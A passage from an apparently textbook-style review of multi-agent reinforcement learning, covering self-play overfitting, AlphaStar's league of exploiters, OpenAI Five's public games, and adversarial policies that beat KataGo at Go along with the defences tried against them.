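In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that both collections contain only rock and that step 2 always picks a Nash equilibrium of the table. The best response to rock is paper. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the best response is then scissors. Once the collections contain all three gestures, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no new policy can beat, whereas naive self-play would return to rock.

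Different rules for step 2 turn the algorithm into older methods. Putting all the weight on the newest frozen policy produces a chain of best responses, while weighting all earlier policies equally produces fictitious play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, states that the mixtures converge to a Nash equilibrium if step 2 finds exact equilibria and step 3 finds exact best responses, but reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses.

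Lanctot and colleagues also warn against relying on equilibrium mixtures alone. An equilibrium may never use some of the policies in the collection, so a learner would get no practice in situations that only those policies create. They therefore gave every policy at least a small probability.

The laser tag experiments used a faster version that trains a fixed number of levels at the same time, with each level learning against a mixture of the levels below. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten, so most of the improvement came by the fifth level. In pathfinding, where there was almost no overfitting to reduce, the method lowered the scores of agents that had trained together from 108.73 to 90.15.

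At any moment in step 3, the learner's opponents are frozen. In laser tag, then, agents trained against a varied set of frozen opponents were less brittle than agents trained with a single partner that kept learning. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) applies the same idea to cooperation with people. Its method trains 32 partners separately and saves a copy of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new learner then practises with these 96 frozen partners. When *JaxAHT* compared such methods on partners that the learners had not trained with, this one was among the three strongest overall.

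### Competitive overfitting

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggests that programs trained by self-play do well against human experts because the games are competitive. A human's suboptimal move only helps the program, whereas a partner's unexpected move in a cooperative game can hurt both players. This reasoning holds for an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game, but a trained network may be far from equilibrium.

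*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports an extreme example. Two players move around a 10 × 10 grid and paint the squares they stand on. They can also lock a square so that the other player cannot repaint it, and whoever holds the most squares after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two networks against each other and tested one of them against an opponent that acts at random. That network won 73.5% of games after 8,000 training episodes but only 21.6% after 12,000, far less than the 50% that another random player would win.

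Throughout this collapse, the network's win rate against its training partner stayed near 50%. That rate measures only their relative strength, so it can stay the same whether both improve or both get worse. Singh calls the failure *competitive overfitting* and attributes it to each network adapting ever more closely to the other's habits. *PillagerBench* (2025) reports a similar decline for language-model agents in one of two Minecraft contests, the one where the opponent's strategy mattered more.

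Singh describes the result as a Nash equilibrium between two specialized policies. It cannot be an equilibrium if only winning counts, because in a symmetric game an equilibrium policy would not lose to a random player on average. But training also rewarded each player for gaining and locking squares, so a network could have collected reward in ways that did not help it win.

Singh's remedy was to replace the learning partner with a fixed opponent, the random player, in 20% of training episodes. Over ten training runs, the resulting networks won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random player, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. But because the networks had now trained against the random player, these results do not show that they would cope with an unfamiliar opponent. The evidence for the original collapse also comes from a single run.

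Another run suggests the remedy is not always enough. Singh kept the random player in 20% of episodes but stopped rescaling the network's inputs to a common range. By episode 8,400, the network was winning 97–100% of its recent training games, but at the end of training it won 12.6% of its games against the random player.

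## StarCraft II: training against a league

Singh's remedy for competitive overfitting was to add games against one fixed opponent to self-play. DeepMind, an AI company, used a far larger mixture of opponents to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. By the end of 44 days of training, AlphaStar's possible opponents included almost 900 frozen networks. Most of them came from *exploiters*, agents that train only to find weaknesses in other agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the method.

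In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They act at the same time. Each sees only the areas near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the other is building. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with different units and buildings.

### Forgetting in self-play

An army that beats one opponent may lose to another. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about the finished program, compares three Protoss units (void rays, stalkers and immortals) to rock, paper and scissors. A program in plain self-play, which trains only against its latest copy, can cycle through such units and can also forget how to beat them. Once the copy stops building void rays, the program gets no more practice against them, and further training may erase what it had learned.

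The post also describes how a learner can abandon a good strategy without cycling between strategies, even though no opponent has found a counter to it. Some armies are easy to control and others take long practice. A learner does badly at first with a difficult army, so it builds that army less often, practises less with it and does even worse.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a small example from another video game, in which a self-play program fought one-on-one duels. A new version started losing a lot of health at the beginning of each game. It turned out to be baiting its training partners, all copies of itself, into attacking too aggressively. With more self-play, the program learned to counter the bait and the problem went away.

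Fictitious self-play, which draws opponents evenly from all past versions, avoids cycles in theory, but DeepMind found that it did not produce strong StarCraft agents. One reason is that the learner wastes many games on old versions it nearly always beats. Another is that losses to a rare but strong counter-strategy barely change the learner's average win rate. With 900 frozen opponents, a learner could lose every game to one of them and lower its average by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

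### How the league works

Twelve agents learn at the same time. Each starts as a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players, then improves by reinforcement learning. From time to time, the system adds a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a permanent opponent. The agents have three roles.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
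| Opponents | Themselves and the whole league | The current main agents | The whole league |
| When a frozen copy joins | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | On beating every league member in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | Each time a copy joins | With 25% probability each time a copy joins |

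*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calculates that 2 × 10⁹ steps took AlphaStar about 12 hours. A main exploiter therefore had at most about a day to find a weakness before it restarted from the imitation network. The resets push exploiters toward new attacks, since an exploiter that kept its network would tend to refine its old attack.

A main agent plays 35% of its games against itself and 50% against frozen league members. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and, to counter forgetting, old main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, it uses those games for self-play.

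The method for picking frozen opponents is *prioritized fictitious self-play*. If x_B is the learner's win rate against opponent B, the probability of playing B next is

f(x_B) / (the sum of f(x_C) over all candidates C).

The usual weighting function is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵏ, where x is the learner's win rate against an opponent and k is a positive number. The learner plays more games against opponents that often beat it and none against those it always beats. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength. Main exploiters use this alternative to practise against older main agents when the current ones are too strong for them.

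| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Even mixture | f = 1 − x | f = (1 − x)² | f = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

As k grows, the learner plays nearly all its games against the hardest opponent. Training then comes close to maximizing its worst result against the league, whereas an even mixture of opponents maximizes its average result. This still doesn't minimize exploitability, because training against the league protects the learner only from attacks that some member has found.

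Exploiters are overfitted on purpose. Like an adversarial policy, a main exploiter trains to beat particular agents, and losing to others does not matter. The poker counter-strategies were also poor competitors but good tests of their targets. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws instead of trying to win tournaments. The main agents keep training, so they can learn to defend against each attack.

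Results within the league show how narrow the exploiters were. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. In each cycle, every one of the three players had to beat the next in at least 70% of games. The larger number of exploiters explains little of the gap. Calculations by Han and colleagues imply that about 260 of the 900 frozen players were main agents. On that basis, about 1 in 40 trios containing an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with 1 in 14,000 trios of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the league seems to have prevented most of the cycling that its designers feared.

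### Training with parts of the league removed

To find out which parts of their method mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test agents, using the Elo system from chess. On their scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, and the game's built-in Elite bot scores 603.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
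|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Vinyals and colleagues measure exploitability by *relative population performance*, which is a league's expected score against a rival league when each plays its equilibrium mixture of members. A higher score is better. The score rose tenfold with exploiters in the league, but it covers the whole league, including the exploiters, so it doesn't show that the main agents alone became that much harder to exploit. The main agents' Elo rating rose by 284 points, which is cleaner evidence that training against exploiters helped them.

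A separate comparison, without exploiters, varied how the main agents chose opponents. Its measure of forgetting was the agent's win rate against the past version of itself that was hardest to beat, averaged over training.

| Choice of opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritized only | 1273 | 70% |
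| Even mixture (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |

Plain self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best method, but at a typical moment in training, its agent won less than half its games against one of its earlier versions. Agents trained by the two methods without self-play forgot little but improved slowly. Agents trained on a mix of self-play and prioritized opponents improved as fast as with self-play alone and forgot as little as those trained without it.

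The forgetting was mild. The agent's 46% win rate put it slightly behind an earlier version of itself, whereas Singh's network ended up losing to random play. But the win rate was measured only against the agent's earlier versions, which may all have shared a weakness that a different kind of opponent would expose.

### Exploiters and human games

AlphaStar also relied heavily on recorded human games. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much these games contributed by adding one use of them at a time, again without exploiters.

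| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1540 |

The agent trained without human games was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" computer player, which scored 418. A beginner has almost no chance of discovering a working StarCraft strategy by accident, because building an army and using it well takes thousands of correct steps.

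The penalty used *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a trained policy has moved from its starting policy. Adding the penalty raised the rating by 380 points, while reinforcement learning without it had gained only 84 over imitation. The penalty kept the agent close to human play, which preserved strategies the agent would otherwise have abandoned during training.

Human games therefore added far more to playing strength than exploiters did. The agent learned to play from human games, which also kept its strategies varied, and the exploiters then found faults in its play. The two contributions are hard to separate completely because every exploiter also started from the imitation network, and the comparisons include no league with exploiters but without human games.

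### People against frozen agents

DeepMind tested the final version of AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's online service, where it played 30 games with each of the three races. It reached Grandmaster level with all three and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. It played anonymously, so its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if opponents played it repeatedly.

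The recordings do contain signs of weakness. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", a very early attack with gun emplacements.

An earlier version had already lost to a professional in public. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which first announced the program that January, reports that it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind drew agents from the league's equilibrium mixture without replacement, so the players met a different one each game. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the site TeamLiquid, the agents preferred different strategies. What a player learned about one agent might therefore not help against the next. As in rock-paper-scissors,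 a mixture of strategies can be hard to exploit even if each strategy in it is easy to exploit alone.

On January 24, 2019, MaNa won a live game against a new agent that had trained for seven days. This agent saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, whereas the December agents saw all visible areas at once. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to a blatant failure in how the agent managed its units, which MaNa exploited. Synced (2019) also reports that MaNa quickly spotted a shortcoming. DeepMind's account confirms the result but does not describe the tactic.

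This was only one game, and the short training and the new camera may have contributed to the loss. But DeepMind's internal leaderboard had rated the camera version above 7,000, well above its estimate for MaNa. That rating did not reveal the weakness MaNa found within one game.

OpenAI made a more systematic attempt to find such weaknesses in OpenAI Five, its program for full games of Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, to avoid "strategy collapse". Each past version i had a score q_i, and the chance of picking it was proportional to e^(q_i). The score fell whenever the current program beat that version, so easily beaten versions appeared less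 often. The method resembles prioritized fictitious self-play, but OpenAI Five had no exploiters.

OpenAI had reason to expect that people would find ways to exploit OpenAI Five. Its one-on-one program beat top professionals in 2017, but visitors to a tournament played over 1,000 games against it and found three kinds of successful exploit. In one, a player lured the small computer-controlled soldiers into a long chase around the map until the program's tower fell. OpenAI (2019) said it did not know how vulnerable OpenAI Five would be to such exploits.

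In April 2019, days after OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, OpenAI let the public play it for four days. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. These wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned; without them, the rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) and GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* report that one team won ten games and a few others won three in a row, though they count these teams differently. The other 28 winning teams won 32 games between them, so at least 24 of them won only once. Repeatable wins were possible but very rare. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the easy exploits that work against hand-written programs.

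The public won only 0.6% of its games against OpenAI Five, but this does not mean that OpenAI Five had low exploitability. The public teams played little more than two games each on average. Berner and colleagues later trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the training environment. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, even though it had not trained specifically to beat it.

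### Replications with less computing power

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league for Zerg-against-Zerg games on one map. Within five days, nearly all their agents were building the same five kinds of unit, and the other kinds gradually disappeared. An earlier attempt with a different network ran for over 20 days and ended with much the same units.

They blame this partly on a lack of computing power. AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times as fast as Tencent's, so its exploiters could start from the imitation network and catch up with the main agents within a day. Tencent's exploiters would have needed more than ten days for the same number of steps, and with fewer steps they were too weak to be useful. Varied play may also bring little advantage in this match-up. Even AlphaStar built only four kinds of fighting unit in its public Zerg-against-Zerg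 games.

TStarBot-X therefore gave its exploiters a head start. Some began from one of six imitation networks, each specialized in a particular unit or strategy from human games. Others continued from earlier exploiters that could still win games against the main agent. Agents in the new league built a much wider range of units, although this does not directly measure how exploitable the main agent was.

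Strong exploiters also caused a new kind of overfitting. At one point, the main agent began building anti-aircraft defences whenever its opponent walled off its base, before seeing any aircraft. A powerful exploiter at that stage of training always followed a wall with a fast air attack, and the main agent had learned to expect the same from any opponent that built a wall.

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, focused on making better exploiters for their program, ROA-Star. In AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters had become less successful over time, and Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their own copy of AlphaStar but suspected that the exploiters were missing weaknesses that still existed. An exploiter that explores such a large game freely rarely finds a new way to beat a strong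 agent.

ROA-Star gave most exploiters a specific strategy to follow. One type started from the latest main agent and refined a strategy that already worked well for that agent. Another started from the imitation network and learned a strategy that the main agent had hardly explored. ROA-Star also trained its agents to predict what their opponents were building and rewarded them for scouting.

After five days, the researchers compared the versions by each main agent's lowest win rate against any of the others. The copy of AlphaStar scored 6%. Adding only the new exploiters raised this to 21%, adding only prediction and scouting raised it to 19%, and adding both raised it to 50%. After ten days, the researchers tested the main agents of ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy against every agent from both leagues.

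| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |

The average win rates differ by 14 percentage points and the worst-case win rates by 43. A developer who looked only at the averages would not have guessed that some opponent beat the AlphaStar copy in 99% of games. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star, since its main agent had trained against the stronger set of exploiters, which the copy had never played. The copy trained for ten days with much less computing power than DeepMind used, so its 1% worst-case win rate is not an estimate for the original AlphaStar.

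Huang and colleagues then let three professionals play 20 games each against ROA-Star and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy to beat it continually. But ROA-Star was ahead of all three players at first, so the two who drew must have won more than half of their later games. A short match would have overstated ROA-Star's strength against players who had time to study it.

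## Go: adversaries trained against a frozen KataGo

The professionals who looked for weaknesses in ROA-Star had 20 games each, whereas an adversarial policy can play a million games against a frozen victim. Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies*, used this method on simulated robots that had learned two-player contests by self-play. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, note that the adversaries needed only 3% as much training as their victims. In one contest, the adversary had to stop the victim from getting past. It learned to fall over and curl into a ball, which would fail against most opponents but made the victim unstable. Further training against this adversary protected the victim from it, but a newly trained adversary beat the victim again, and the victim had become worse against ordinary opponents.

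Those robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after White receives a bonus for moving second.

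KataGo's neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can play directly from the move probabilities, at about the level of a weak professional. Normally it also uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. Where it is KataGo's turn, at a position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

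V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning across the positions already explored after c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. S is the number of positions explored from a given point onward, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has hardly explored. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network and follows the move that looks worst for KataGo.

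Each such step is called a *visit*, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked becomes stronger than the best human players at about 128 visits per move. With 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

KataGo learned by self-play. Training pushed its move probabilities toward the moves its search preferred, and its estimates of each game's outcome toward the actual result.

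### Victim-play

To train an adversary, Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training method and made four changes. They call the result *victim-play*.

1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself.
2. It learns only from the positions where it was the one to move, so it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it draws the move from KataGo's own network. The adversary can therefore plan around the mistakes that KataGo will probably make.
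4. It faces a series of stronger and stronger victims. A network with random starting weights would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so training begins with an early version. Once the adversary wins more than half its games, a later version takes over. After the final version, the researchers kept the network the same and repeatedly doubled its search, up to 131,072 visits.

The third change requires the attacker to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to see its weights. The method predicts the moves the network would make without search, so it is only approximate against a victim that searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search inside the adversary's search, which predicts the victim better but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

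### The passing trick

The first adversary was trained against KataGo with search turned off. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

The adversary surrounds one corner of the board and scatters a few stones across the rest, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules in use, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The scattered stones therefore keep much of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full. In 250 sample games, KataGo's network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. It predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

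Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were doomed and remove them before counting, so this can look like a dispute over rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules at least as often as under any other set, and that they had configured it to play by them. The weakness was real, but a little search removed most of it. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, even the adversary with the exact simulation won only 8%.

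The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. But the rule can also stop KataGo from passing in positions where it should, because any other move would lose stones. Another adversary learned to produce such positions, and it consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched one.

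### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got an adversary with a completely different strategy. It proceeds in four stages:

1. The adversary builds a small group that appears to be doomed, in an area that KataGo is likely to control.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
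4. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring at once, which decides the game.

KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring or by connecting the ring to other stones. A person who had played for a few months might see the danger. In one analysed game, the adversary began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. For most of such a game, the network's estimate of KataGo's chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

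| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The attack also works against the unpatched KataGo, so it does not depend on the patch. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable against a program using far more search than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

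Training this adversary took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and less than 2% as many games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

More search helps KataGo, but the adversary can partly compensate. The researchers took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an older adversary, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The final adversary had trained against deeper search, and its captures came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 for the older one. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move when given 1 billion.

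Despite this success, the adversaries are bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both the passing and the cyclic adversary. The cyclic adversary also played the public on a Go server for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modeled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

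The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles become narrower toward the highest levels of skill, and Wang and colleagues present their result as surprising given that view. The cycle shows that very high average skill doesn't guarantee against losing to a particular weak player. Because it includes a beginner as well as a superhuman program, it doesn't show that the best players form cycles among themselves.

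### Approximate exploitability

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so an adversary's results give only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, as with JiangJun. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. If an adversary wins a share w of its games, its victim's exploitability is then at least 2w − 1. For KataGo, this bound is 0.95 at 4,096 visits and 0.44 at 10 million visits, out of a maximum of 1.

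Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method, *approximate best response*, in *Approximate exploitability*. It also uses the victim's network during its search and trains against a victim whose search gradually increases. They attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, the self-play program whose training method KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits, which gives lower bounds on exploitability of 0.8 and 0.3.

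A better-trained adversary might have won more games against AlphaZero, so these results do not show that AlphaZero is sounder than KataGo. Wang and colleagues could only estimate AlphaZero's strength through chains of comparisons with other programs, and their estimates range from the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the weakness comes from an accident in KataGo's code, but only KataGo was clearly superhuman in these experiments.

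### A specialized adversary and a widespread weakness

The adversary illustrates what can happen when a policy trains to beat one frozen opponent. Like the poker counter-strategies, it wins heavily against its target and poorly against others. The passing adversary even lost ground against an older version of KataGo as it kept training against the newest one, and its win rate there fell to about 22%. Without retraining, the cyclic adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. (Even this is more than the best human players could expect.)

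KataGo's own failure has a different cause, because it trained by self-play rather than against a frozen opponent. Both sides misjudged ring-shaped groups in the same way, so neither side attacked them or learned to defend them. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge such groups, which rarely occur in normal play. The crouching player exposed a similar gap in Firoiu and colleagues' fighting-game agent.

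The weakness extends beyond the network the adversary trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help, winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two more programs.

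The idea behind the attack therefore transfers well to other opponents, even though the adversary's exact policy does not. Like a timing trick in computer chess, the attack can beat many opponents without being good play.

### Training on known attack positions

Since the weakness comes from positions that self-play rarely produces, the natural remedy is to train on them. From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

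The defence worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then retuned the adversary against networks that had received the new training. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) extended this work to newer networks. They report that retuning raised the cyclic adversary's win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, but they give no visit count with this headline figure. At 4,096 visits, their retuned adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network.

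They also found a new attack that doesn't use rings, the "gift" adversary, which induces KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, well more than that network needs for superhuman play. Its win rate fell sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits.

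In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the other's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retuned the 2023 cyclic adversary again, with less than a tenth of the computing power already used to train it. The new version made larger, more elongated rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

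Pelrine copied this last attack by hand on the third attempt, against the December network with 4,096 visits. To a human player, all these variants are the same trick and call for the same defence. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. A defence built from known attacks can overfit to them, just as a learner can overfit to its opponent. Developers who retrain a judge on its known failures run a similar risk.

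### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one set of attacks is too narrow, a defender can keep generating new ones. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo first played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the updated KataGo.

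KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the next adversary usually found another way to beat it, at least when KataGo searched little. After the ninth round, the latest adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

That adversary had trained against KataGo in every round. To imitate an outside attacker, the researchers also trained an adversary that never played the intermediate versions. They started it from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before the original had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary won 81% of games against the final KataGo with 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to produce that KataGo, including the power used to train the adversaries in earlier rounds. It also captured rings, although its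 starting strategy did not depend on them.

Defensive training made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The original network won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits, though both remained superhuman. Training the nine adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the nine rounds of training the network to stop them.

The procedure resembled AlphaStar's league but had far less variety. Each adversary began from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters were regularly reset, and all nine adversaries captured rings.

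### A different kind of network

The fault may have been in the network's design. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose design is public use convolutional networks, which analyse small neighbouring areas of the board and combine the results. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large groups.

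Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, a design that lets distant parts of the board influence each other directly. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

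Counting all its earlier training, the adversary had used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer program, although the retuning alone took less. The result still shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because it offers only one opponent, with the same strength and the same way of judging positions. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, but theirs was already vulnerable on 13 × 13 boards, where a network should need less depth to take in the whole position.

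Two positions on an 11 × 11 board isolate the error. Black was winning in both. The first contained a complete ring, and the transformer program gave White an average 80% chance of winning. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate fell to 2%. With 2,048 visits instead of 512, the program evaluated the first position correctly too.

### What the defences achieved at high search

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, together with their training cost as a share of their victim's, by Tseng and colleagues' estimates. (They put the original attack at 10% instead of 14% because they estimate a higher cost for training KataGo.)

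| KataGo version | Adversary | Share of victim's computing power | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at higher search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 13% | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 13% | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Retuned cyclic | 9% | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 26% | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
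| After nine rounds | Outside attacker | 5% | 4% | none at 8,192 |

Every defended version lost less often at high search than the undefended version did at 10 million visits. The outside attacker won often at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096. A second outside attacker, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, saw its win rate fall from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096.

Those last results don't show that the defence succeeded, because the ninth-round adversary won most of its games against the same KataGo at the same level of search. The two outside attackers had failed to find a form of attack that survived deeper search. A developer who tested the defence with only one or two new adversaries could easily have overestimated it.

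For the same reason, the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat between December 2023 and May 2024. The adversary trained against the May network also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games compared with 27% for the earlier adversary. Training results depend heavily on luck. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether their stalled attackers would eventually have done the same.

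### Larger populations of opponents

Both Go studies suggest training against a population of different opponents, as in AlphaStar's league or policy-space response oracles, but neither tested this in Go. Czempin and Gleave tested it in two much smaller games. They trained one main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The two sides trained alternately, first the opponents against the frozen main agent, then the main agent against all the frozen opponents. After this training, they froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it.

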